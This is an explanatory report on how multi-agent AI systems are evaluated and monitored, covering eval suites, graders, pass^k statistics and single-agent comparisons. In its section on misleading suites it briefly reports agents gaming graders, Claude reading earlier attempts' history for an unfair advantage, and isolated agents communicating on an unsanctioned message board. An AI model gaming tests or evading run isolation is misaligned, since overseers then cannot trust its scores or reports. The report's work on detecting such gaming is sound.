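# Evaluating and Monitoring Multi-Agent AI Systems

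## What a system of cooperating agents is and why it needs its own tests

A multi-agent AI system consists of several language-model agents working on one task and the software that connects them. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, in a loop and reading the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes the research feature in the company's Claude models, gives nearly the same definition. The smallest systems have two agents, one that writes and one that checks. A much larger one, which Anthropic described in November 2026, used a team of 1,000 agents to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

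Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives three practical reasons developers split work among agents. A model's answers can get worse as irrelevant material builds up in its input, some tasks have parts that can run in parallel, and an agent chooses better among a handful of tools than among forty. The guide also warns that some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that better instructions to a single agent worked just as well.

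A run is one execution of the whole system on one task, from request to final result. An eval suite is a fixed set of tasks with graders, which are the code, models or people that decide whether a run succeeded. Developers run the suite before release and again whenever they change something. A trace is the linked record of everything that happened in one run, including each model call, tool call and message between agents. Monitoring means watching a live system's runs for real users, usually without knowing the right answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and uses both "trace" and "transcript" for the record of a run.

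### Three common arrangements

In the first common arrangement, a lead agent divides the task among workers and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this design. Its weak point is that everything passes through the lead agent, so if one worker finds something that matters to another, the lead agent has to notice and pass it on. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a version in which a manager agent also checks progress after each round and writes a new plan when the team stalls, within limits that the developer sets.

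A fixed pipeline needs no manager. Microsoft defines it as a chain of agents in a predefined order, each of which processes the previous agent's output. The fixed order makes a pipeline easy to test stage by stage, but an early error reaches the end unless a later stage checks for it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which a pipeline's later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

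In a group conversation, which Microsoft calls group chat, all the agents read and write in one shared discussion, so less information gets lost between them, but they also sway one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* gives an example in which criticism from other agents pushed out a correct minority view.

All three arrangements depend on handoffs, in which one agent passes a task and its context to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, for cases where a specialist takes over the next reply to the user rather than just helping a manager behind the scenes.

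### One request, six agents

A hypothetical research assistant, built roughly like Anthropic's research system, has a lead agent, three search workers, a writer and a citation checker. A user asks it how Norway, Germany and France subsidise home heat pumps, and how many each country installed last year.

The lead agent writes three briefs, one per country, and hands each to a worker. The workers search at the same time. Each reads a few dozen pages and returns half a page of findings with links. The lead agent sees that the French figure is missing, sends the worker assigned to France back for it, and then merges the findings into an outline for the writer. The writer produces two pages with a table comparing the three countries. The citation checker then opens every linked page and confirms that it supports the sentence that cites it. The user gets the report a few minutes after asking.

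Now suppose the Norwegian statistics count every heat pump, including units that heat a single room, while the German ones count only systems that heat a whole house. The German worker read the footnote about this but left it out of the summary because the brief asked only for a number. The writer compared the two figures and concluded that Norwegians install far more heat pumps per household. The checker found each figure on its source page and passed the report.

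The conclusion is unfounded, yet every agent would have done well in a test of its own job. The worker found the right figure, the writer wrote clearly from the notes, and the checker confirmed the citations. The failure came from the brief and from what the worker left out at the handoff. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that checking each component cannot replace checking the system, since interactions can cause failures that no single component shows. The software would not have raised an alarm either. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

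### Multiplying the parts

The obvious way to estimate how often the whole succeeds is to multiply the success rates of the parts. The assistant's work has five stages: dividing the question, searching, combining the findings, writing and checking. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent of one another, the success rate of the whole is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

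Nearly one user in four would get a bad report, even though each stage looks excellent. To raise the whole system's success rate to 95%, each stage would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

*Maat* (2026), a proposal for checks between agents, treats this calculation only as intuition. Later agents reuse what earlier ones produced, so an early defect can grow as it passes through the system. The calculation also assumes that stages fail independently. Without that assumption, if every stage must still succeed, the five scores are consistent with any overall success rate from 75% to 95%. The rate is 75% if no two stages ever fail on the same run, because failures then spoil 5 × 5% = 25% of runs. It is 95% if all five stages always fail on the same runs.

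Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the lower limit soon becomes useless, because with four stages that each succeed 75% of the time, it is zero. Even these bounds assume that each stage does as well in the system as it did in testing. A developer who tests the writer alone will probably give it tidy notes, but in a real run it gets whatever the lead agent merged.

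The multiplication also leaves out that a later stage can repair an earlier failure. In an invented example, each of the first four stages succeeds 95% of the time, so about 81% of drafts reach the checker without faults. If the checker catches 60% of the faulty drafts and has them corrected, but spoils 1% of the good ones, the whole system succeeds about 92% of the time. This checker would still have missed the heat-pump error, because it checked only citations.

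### When agents fail together

Agents that share a false premise can miss each other's errors. Suppose all six agents run on one model, whose training left it with the false premise that France ended its subsidy in 2024. The French worker does not look for current rules, the writer does not notice that they are missing, and the checker finds an old page that supports the sentence. If the writer makes an error in 5% of reports and the checker independently misses 5% of errors, one report in 400 goes out with an error. If they fail on the same reports, the checker catches almost none of the errors, and the rate stays close to one in 20.

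Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how strong this overlap can be in an experiment of 18,000 tasks, graded by code rather than by a model, in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small model, mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. With that much overlap, the writer and checker above would fail together on 4.7% of reports, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. The 90% comes from one model in one kind of handoff and will not carry over exactly to a checker. The experiment's comparison between pairs of models carries over better. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between the agents' failures, but choosing that model from another vendor brought no further significant gain.

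Voting among agents has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

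A scheme that picks one model's answer also cannot succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model missed the same 17, or 5.2%, which is more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models predict. The exact rate is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number and a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. The limit does not apply to a system that composes a new answer from several partial ones, as the research assistant does.

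*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a working pipeline that reads official hazard codes for chemicals from saved web pages. Three models each performed the last step and then voted on the result. On chemicals with several codes, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70, while the vote failed in one of 70. The vote protected against the weakest model without clearly beating the best. The test covered only nine chemicals, too few to support finer distinctions. Whatever the sample size, voting at the last step cannot correct a mistake that all three models receive from the step before.

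A later agent may hide an earlier error, pass it on or make it worse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the conditions under which agents amplify or dampen one another's errors as an open question. Until someone answers it, a developer has to measure the whole system.

### How far a model's own score predicts its value to a team

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measured what a model adds to a team by removing it and recording how far the team's score drops. If the score barely drops, the model was redundant, and if it rises, the model was doing harm. They did this for five pools of models, twelve ways of combining them and twelve sets of tasks, and compared each drop with the model's score when working alone. The drop and the solo score had no statistically significant relationship in 12 of 15 groups of results, and only a weak one in the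 other three, with a correlation of at most 0.29.

Strong models can still be valuable to a team. If one is removed but another remains, the team's performance drops little, so the measure records a small contribution. The tasks were also mostly benchmark questions, which are very different from an hour of web research. Even so, a leaderboard gives a developer little evidence for choosing team members.

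Working together seems to be a separate skill from working alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that models that did well alone did worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) attributed 80–86% of a similar loss to coordination and the rest to reasoning. The software connecting the agents matters too. When Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The project succeeded after switching to a shared platform that kept a map of which statements depended on which. This is a company's account of one project, with no comparison group, but a score for the model alone could not have predicted either outcome.

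### What a single-model benchmark leaves out

A benchmark for one model usually supplies a complete question and grades the answer, so it doesn't test how agents divide work. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, a vague brief about the semiconductor shortage led one worker to study the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others ran the same search on current supply chains. Such a benchmark also doesn't test handoffs between agents, where summaries can lose details.

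Single-agent testing rarely checks whether agents stop at the right time. Anthropic reports that checking agents tend to declare success after only one or two tests pass. Agents can also stop too late, as when two of them keep answering each other's notes without getting closer to a result. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes failure to recognize when to stop in MAST, its taxonomy of failures.

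Agents can reach a good result in many ways, which makes grading harder. One run of the heat-pump request might use three sources and another ten, and both reports could be right. A grader that requires particular steps will fail good work. Anthropic describes a model that found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. It failed the test as written, though its solution was better for the user.

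Identical requests also produce different runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that the system is reliable. The measure pass^k is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. If each run has a 75% chance of success, three runs all succeed only 42% of the time (0.75^3).

Multi-agent systems also tend to cost more to run. Providers charge by the token, the small piece of text that models read and write, and Anthropic reports that a multi-agent system typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. An accuracy score alone cannot show whether an improvement in accuracy is worth the extra cost.

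Researchers and developers study these matters with six kinds of evidence, which answer different questions about a system like the research assistant.

| Kind of evidence | What someone does | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | Runs the same tasks through two systems that differ in one respect | Would one agent with the same budget have written a better heat-pump report? |
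| Annotated traces | Reads the records of many runs and labels what went wrong | How often do workers drop details that the writer needs? |
| Replay experiment | Re-executes a recorded run up to a chosen step, changes that step and lets the run continue | If the German worker had kept the footnote, would the report have come out right? |
| Stress test | Sends many requests at once, or breaks a tool on purpose | What happens to speed, cost and quality when 500 users ask together or the search engine fails? |
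| Observation of live systems | Records and samples the runs made for real users | What goes wrong on requests that nobody thought to test, and does it change over time? |
| Reports by the teams themselves | Surveys developers or reads their published accounts | What do companies check before release, and what do they believe helped? |

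## How an end-to-end eval suite is built and scored

To build an end-to-end eval suite for the research assistant, a developer chooses the requests, gives every run the same starting conditions and writes graders. The developer also decides in advance which results will stop a release, and runs each task several times.

### Choosing tasks and fixing the starting conditions

The best tasks come from past failures. Anthropic's guide to evals recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from bug reports, support requests and developers' existing manual checks. Anthropic started the suite for its own research system with about 20 queries. The heat-pump request belongs in the assistant's suite because it exposed a faulty comparison. The blogger slavadubrov, in *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, advises keeping one task from each group of similar failures, since near-duplicates enlarge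 a suite without testing for new kinds of failure. A team with no users yet can have a model draft tasks, provided a person approves each expected answer.

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a result. "Compare heat-pump installations in Norway, Germany and France" fails this test because one expert might accept a count of all units while another might count only whole-house systems. The request should name one definition, or the grading criteria should require the report to state that the national figures use different definitions. The developer should also write a reference solution, a report that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work.

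A suite that rewards only one behaviour will encourage too much of it. Anthropic warns that testing only the cases where an agent should search the web can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The research assistant's suite therefore needs a question with a one-line answer, which should not take three workers. It also needs a question about a figure that nobody has published, to test whether the assistant reports that the figure is unpublished.

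Every run should start clean, without files, notes or cached pages from earlier runs. The web is harder to reset, since a statistics office may revise a page between the old version's run and the new one's. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) recommends freezing the test environment and avoiding websites that keep changing. The developer could save a few thousand pages and give the workers a search engine limited to them. The team still needs some runs on the real web, because the saved copy will go out of date and can't show whether a live site has started blocking the assistant.

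### Testing one agent, one handoff and the whole run

A test of one agent gives it fixed input and grades its output. The German worker, for example, gets a prepared brief and ten saved pages, and code checks whether it returns the right number. These tests are cheap to run, and a failure shows which agent is responsible. They miss errors that the input would contain in a real run, because the developer supplies it.

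A handoff test examines what passes between two agents. According to Anthropic's account of its research system, a worker's brief must contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. A grader can check each brief for these. To test what the worker sends back, the developer can plant a footnote in a saved page ("includes units that heat a single room") and check whether it reaches the lead agent. That test would have caught the lost footnote in the heat-pump run. But handoff tests cover only the losses that somebody thought to look for, and the receiving agent may still ignore a detail that arrives intact.

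Only a test of the whole run shows whether the user gets a sound report. It takes minutes and many model calls, and a failing grade does not show which agent caused the failure. A passing grade can also hide a weakness. For example, the lead agent may notice a missing figure and send a worker back for it in one run but miss it in the next. It makes sense to run smaller, faster tests after every change and whole-run tests before each release.

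### What each kind of grader can see

An end-state check grades the final result of a run. The best-known example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent handles customer service for a fictional shop or airline while another model plays the customer. Each task is designed to have only one correct final database state. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with that state and checks the agent's replies for required facts, such as a refund amount. The agent can ask its questions in any order because the order isn't graded.

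The research assistant produces only a report, so code can check less of its work. Checkpoints add some detail by grading the run at several stages, such as after the briefs, the searches and the merge. They also allow partial credit, so a run that finds every figure but writes a poor table can score higher than one that finds nothing. Path rules apply to the steps themselves. The strictest rules require one exact sequence of tool calls. Looser ones require certain calls in the right order but allow others in between, and the loosest accept the required calls in any order.

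An LLM judge can grade a report's prose. The judge for Anthropic's research system scored each report on whether claims matched the sources, whether citations supported the claims, whether the report covered the request, how good the sources were, and whether the agents used their tools sensibly. Anthropic tried using several judges, each grading a different part, but found that a single call with a single prompt was the most consistent and matched human judgments best. Its later guide to evals instead recommends a separate judge for each criterion. Neither account gives figures, so a developer has to test both designs against human grades.

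Human graders can notice problems that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic's testers saw that early agents tended to choose content farms (sites written to rank high in search results) over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs.

| Grader | What it could check in a heat-pump report | Main strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | The table has three countries, the links open and the figures match stored answers | Cheap, and gives the same verdict every time | A false conclusion from correct figures |
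| Checkpoint | Each worker returned a figure with its year and definition | Shows how far a run got before it went wrong | Good runs that skip or combine stages |
| Path rule | The checker opened every cited page before approving the report | Catches skipped safeguards | Whether the agent did the step well |
| LLM judge | The comparison uses figures that count the same thing | Reads free text in large amounts | Errors that the judge and the writer share |
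| Human grader | A specialist would rely on the report | Notices unexpected problems | Much of the traffic, because review is slow and costly |

Anthropic's advice is to use code wherever it can settle the matter, models where it cannot, and people mainly to check the other graders.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) treats a judge as an instrument that needs calibration. Specialists first grade the same reports separately, using written criteria. Where they disagree, they revise the criteria and grade new reports. Once they agree well enough, the developer compares the judge's grades with theirs on reports that were not used to write the judge's instructions.

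The plain rate of agreement can make a poor judge look good. Suppose a specialist and a judge each pass 90 of 100 reports and fail 10, but only five of the failures are the same reports. They agree on 90 reports. Yet two graders who gave out passes and fails at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

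κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

In this example the judge passed half of the reports that the specialist failed.

Advice differs on how high kappa should be. slavadubrov would use a judge with a kappa of 0.55 only to sort reports for human review, and considers one near 0.75 good enough to block a release if the consequences of failure are moderate. Jarmak rejects any universal threshold, because kappa depends on how common failures are in the sample. Reporting missed faults and false alarms separately is more informative. In another of Jarmak's examples, a judge catches 32 of 40 faulty outputs (80%) and wrongly fails 12 of 80 sound ones (15%).

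To measure the catch rate, the developer has to search deliberately for faulty reports. If 2% of reports have clear defects, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and a single miss will change the estimated catch rate by 50 percentage points. The developer should include many more faulty reports than normal use would produce, then reweight the results to estimate performance on real traffic.

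Judges also have biases. Zheng and colleagues (2023), whose work Jarmak reviews, found that judges can favor an answer because of its position in a pair, because it is longer, or because they wrote it themselves. A developer can test for position bias by swapping the order of two reports, and for length bias by padding a report with irrelevant detail. Using a judge from a different model family may reduce the preference for its own style. To test for leniency, the developer needs pairs of reports that differ in one important error. For the research assistant, one report in a pair might compare like with like while the other compares all Norwegian heat pumps with German whole-house systems. The developer needs to repeat all these tests when the judge's model or criteria change.

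### The dispute over grading the path

Because agents can succeed in many ways, Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which ran 15 models five times on each task, provides some support for this. It found that agents were far more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. A test that requires one exact sequence would fail runs that differ only in order.

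Some steps, however, are a required part of the task. slavadubrov gives the example of an agent that issues a refund without first verifying the customer's identity. The order record ends up correct, but the same agent would also refund an impostor. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in τ-bench, where an agent can pass after returning an item without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

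Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often τ-bench passes runs like these. They ran three models four times on each task, and GPT-5 judged the runs on six criteria, including whether the agent's actions followed policy and whether its statements matched the data. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of successful runs failed at least one criterion. When violations counted, GPT-5's own pass^4 on the shop tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.24. On the same tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 on results alone, but lost by 0.16 to 0.27 with violations counted.

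These numbers depend heavily on the judge and on the strictness of the rule. Cao and colleagues reviewed 150 of the judge's findings by hand and confirmed 89%. They also reviewed all 131 airline runs the judge had marked as flawed successes and confirmed about 94% to 95%. Both reviews covered only violations the judge had reported, so they don't measure how many it missed. A single violation disqualified a run, so misstating a policy counted as much as taking a forbidden action.

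The faults flagged in a single run can vary greatly in severity. Sharma, Barke and Zorn's *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a model check runs against them. In one airline run, the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings and got a perfect score for the result. AgentPex flagged four minor style faults, four messages that combined text with a tool call, and the agent's failure to confirm that the cancellations had gone through. Only the failure to confirm could have hurt the customer, and the confirmation step came from a plan that AgentPex had generated, not from an explicit airline rule.

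The evidence favours checking a run's path against a short list of rules rather than a full script. A rule belongs in the suite if breaking it would be wrong even when the report comes out well. For example, the research assistant's checker must open each cited page before approving it, and no worker may read the user's private files without permission. A run should not pass or fail based on the number of searches or the order in which workers read pages, although the developer may want to record both because they affect cost.

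### Running each task several times

Repeated runs of a task yield pass^k and a more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, because a customer-service agent has to do the same job properly for one customer after another. If a developer runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

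pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs from the n that contain at least one success. The estimate of pass^k is the share of those groups in which every run succeeds.

Suppose the heat-pump task succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three runs from ten, so

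pass@3 = 1 − C(2, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1 − 0/120 = 1.00

pass^3 = C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 56/120 ≈ 0.47

The first result is 1.00 because only two runs failed, so no group of three can consist entirely of failures. The system might still fail three times in a row in future runs. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.51 for pass^3, but this method overestimates slightly on average because the observed rate is noisy.

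A high pass@k is useful when something can pick the good result out of several, as tests can with code. Someone who asks the research assistant about heat pumps gets one report and cannot easily tell whether it is sound, so the ordinary success rate and pass^k are better measures for this system.

The developer should calculate pass^k for each task and average the results, because pass^k can't be calculated from the suite's overall success rate. A suite with an 80% success rate has a pass^3 of 0.51 if every task succeeds 80% of the time, but 0.80 if 80% of the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2% (0.61^8), so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

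*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-run success rate to separate consistency from overall ability. By this measure, the heat-pump task would score 0.47 / 0.80 ≈ 0.58. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which covers 15 models up to mid-2026, found that consistency remained low in all of them and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

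Developers cannot avoid this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Jarmak cites a 2026 analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. Success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

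### How many tasks a comparison needs

A suite's score is an estimate of how the system would do on all the requests that users might send. Its margin of error depends mainly on the number of tasks. To compare two versions with success rates p₁ and p₂, each run once on its own sample, the usual formula for the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

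The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Anthropic says that one change to the instructions can raise the success rate from 30% to 80% early in development. Detecting a gain that large takes 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.25 ≈ 12 tasks, so a suite of 20 is enough. Telling 80% from 85%, a difference of one task in a suite of 20, takes 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025 ≈ 900 tasks per version.

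Running both versions on the same tasks reduces how many are needed, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each task instead of comparing two averages. If the new version of the research assistant fixes 10% of tasks and breaks 5%, detecting the same five-point gain takes about 460 tasks.

An imperfect judge further increases the number of tasks needed. If the two versions have real success rates of 80% and 85%, a judge that catches 80% of faulty reports and wrongly fails 15% of sound ones would score them at about 72% and 75%. Detecting this smaller gap with separate samples would take about 2,900 tasks per version.

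Repeated runs of the same tasks give less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. A suite with 20 tasks and 10 runs of each produces 200 results, but if the 20 tasks are easier than users' usual requests, the overall score will be too high. One of Miller's examples assumes that the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is then 3.5 percentage points for 200 tasks run once each and 7.1 points for 20 tasks run 10 times each. A developer who treats the 200 repeated results as independent will report a standard error about half as large as it should be.

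Repeating each question helps, up to a limit. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 6.6.

Closely related tasks create the same difficulty. Ten questions about heat pumps in ten countries may all fail for one reason, so they provide less information than ten unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for this on a test with several questions about each reading passage, the standard error tripled. Failing to allow for it seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates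 the corrections for paired and related tasks.

### Blocking a release

The developer should write down the rule for blocking a release before seeing the new version's results. Otherwise, as Jarmak points out, the same drop in scores could block one release and be excused in another. Anthropic separates regression tasks, which the system already handles and should almost always pass, from capability tasks, which it still finds hard. Failures on regression tasks are a reason to block the release. Capability tasks measure progress and can move into the regression set once the system passes them reliably.

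A rule that blocks a release after any failed run will block too many sound releases. Suppose the research assistant has 30 regression tasks, runs each one five times, and has a 99% chance of succeeding on each run. All 150 runs will succeed only 22% of the time (0.99^150), so the rule would block nearly four out of five sound releases. A rule that blocks a release when any task fails at least two of its five runs would block about 3% of sound releases. If one task's success rate fell to 50%, this second rule would catch the drop about 81% of the time.

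The comparison also has to isolate the effect of the change to the assistant. slavadubrov recommends recording the versions of the task set, the application, its instructions, the judge's model and instructions, and the grading code. If the judge changes along with the assistant, nobody can tell which change affected the score. Jarmak advises keeping the old version runnable and rerunning it alongside the new one. If the old version's score has dropped too, the likely cause is the environment or the graders.

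Jarmak gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run of a code-evaluation tool, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the advantage on that task had disappeared. The case for repeated runs is strong, but Jarmak found no direct evidence on how well a team's own release test predicts reliability in live use.

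### How a suite can mislead

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or could not pass even with it, and seven had graders whose results did not match whether the agent had succeeded. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the agent must refuse, so the correct final database is unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. A later audit by Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* left those tasks out and found that the models' accuracy rose significantly.

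Flaws in an eval can also make a system look worse than it is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the benchmark was corrected and the model was run with less restrictive agent software. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is probably broken. To find ambiguous tasks in τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates.

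Some graders are easy to game. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. If the research assistant's grader only checks that a report contains three correct figures, a report that lists every number the workers found will pass. The developer can test for such loopholes by submitting an empty report and one stuffed with numbers, both of which should fail. The agents should also have no access to the answers or grading code. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent scores the work on data that the working agent never sees, and another inspects each run for signs of gaming.

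Reading the records of individual runs can also reveal contact between runs that should be separate. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Runs can also affect one another without contact, as when a machine runs out of memory and many of them fail at once. In all these cases the runs are not independent, so the estimates of pass^k and the standard errors are unreliable.

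In the research assistant, a likely leak is a cache that keeps pages found in one run and makes them available to the next. A developer can look for it by comparing the first run of each task with the tenth. Without a leak, the tenth should do no better on average.

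## Controlled comparisons of agent teams with single agents

An eval suite can also help a developer decide whether the research assistant needs six agents. The developer gives the same requests to a single agent that plans, searches, writes and checks by itself, then compares the reports. For a fair comparison, both systems need the same tasks, model, tools and token budget, but in many published comparisons the token budgets differ.

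### What has to be equal

The type of task can affect token use more than the number of agents does. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used about 121,000 tokens on average, nearly twice as many as multi-agent runs. This was because the single agents received more tasks of a type that requires especially many tokens.

"The same budget" can mean several things. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources to record: thinking tokens (the text a model writes for itself before answering), total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts, and calls to tools or outside checkers. Two systems can rarely match on all six, so the developer should choose which ones to match before seeing results. The match need not be exact. The developer can conclude that a team helps if it beats a single agent that used at least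 as much of the chosen resources, or that it doesn't help if a single agent did as well while using no more.

The result of a comparison can depend on which resource is limited. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Each member of a team reads its own copy of much the same material, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for rereading. Yang and Shi therefore limited the tokens that agents wrote. A company pays for the tokens agents read as well as those they write, so it would also want to compare the total cost of the team and the single agent.

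Models do not always use their full reasoning budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that a single Gemini 2.5 agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below its budget. A team with the same budget made several calls and produced more reasoning. Telling single agents to work through possible interpretations before answering raised their accuracy, mostly for the Gemini models.

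### When extra spending looks like teamwork

A developer can use more compute on one model by letting it think for longer, or by running it several times and taking a vote. A team's success is evidence for the value of teamwork only if the team beats these options. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A model answering once scored 67.0%, and five copies that debated the answer scored 71.5%. A majority vote over the copies' answers from before the debate scored 74.7%, so the debate used more compute than the vote and lowered the score by about three points.

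A fair vote usually needs more answers than the debate has agents. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and, from the second round on, each reads the others' latest answers. The debate then uses as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the fraction of the tokens in one ordinary call that belong to the answer. If three agents debate for two rounds and each answer is as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), k is 6 + 3 = 9, so the developer should compare the debate with a vote over nine answers.

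Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, in which teams appeared to beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the team no longer won when compared with repeated sampling, though most of the 53 original leads were small enough to be chance. The nine studies were not a random sample, and six were sceptical audits, so the proportion does not show how common the problem is. According to Yang and Shi's summary, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) similarly found that automatically designed teams mostly scored below a vote over five answers, at up to ten times the cost. Anthropic's much-quoted 90.2% gain for its research system also did not come from an equal-budget comparison.

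### The argument from lost information

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M the messages that team members write from that material. Since the agents produce M from C, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Messages can leave out information, such as the footnote lost in the heat-pump run.

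Tran and Kiela then tested five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each team the same total thinking budget as the single agent, divided among its members. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

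The inequality compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that proofs of the single agent's superiority assume its accuracy does not fall as its context fills up. Real models do get less accurate, so a team with shorter contexts could do better. The same paper cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into single steps. The inequality also assumes the material is fixed, but three workers searching in parallel may find pages that one agent would not have time to open. Tran and Kiela's single agent answered in one call, so their experiment provides little evidence about long searches.

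### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

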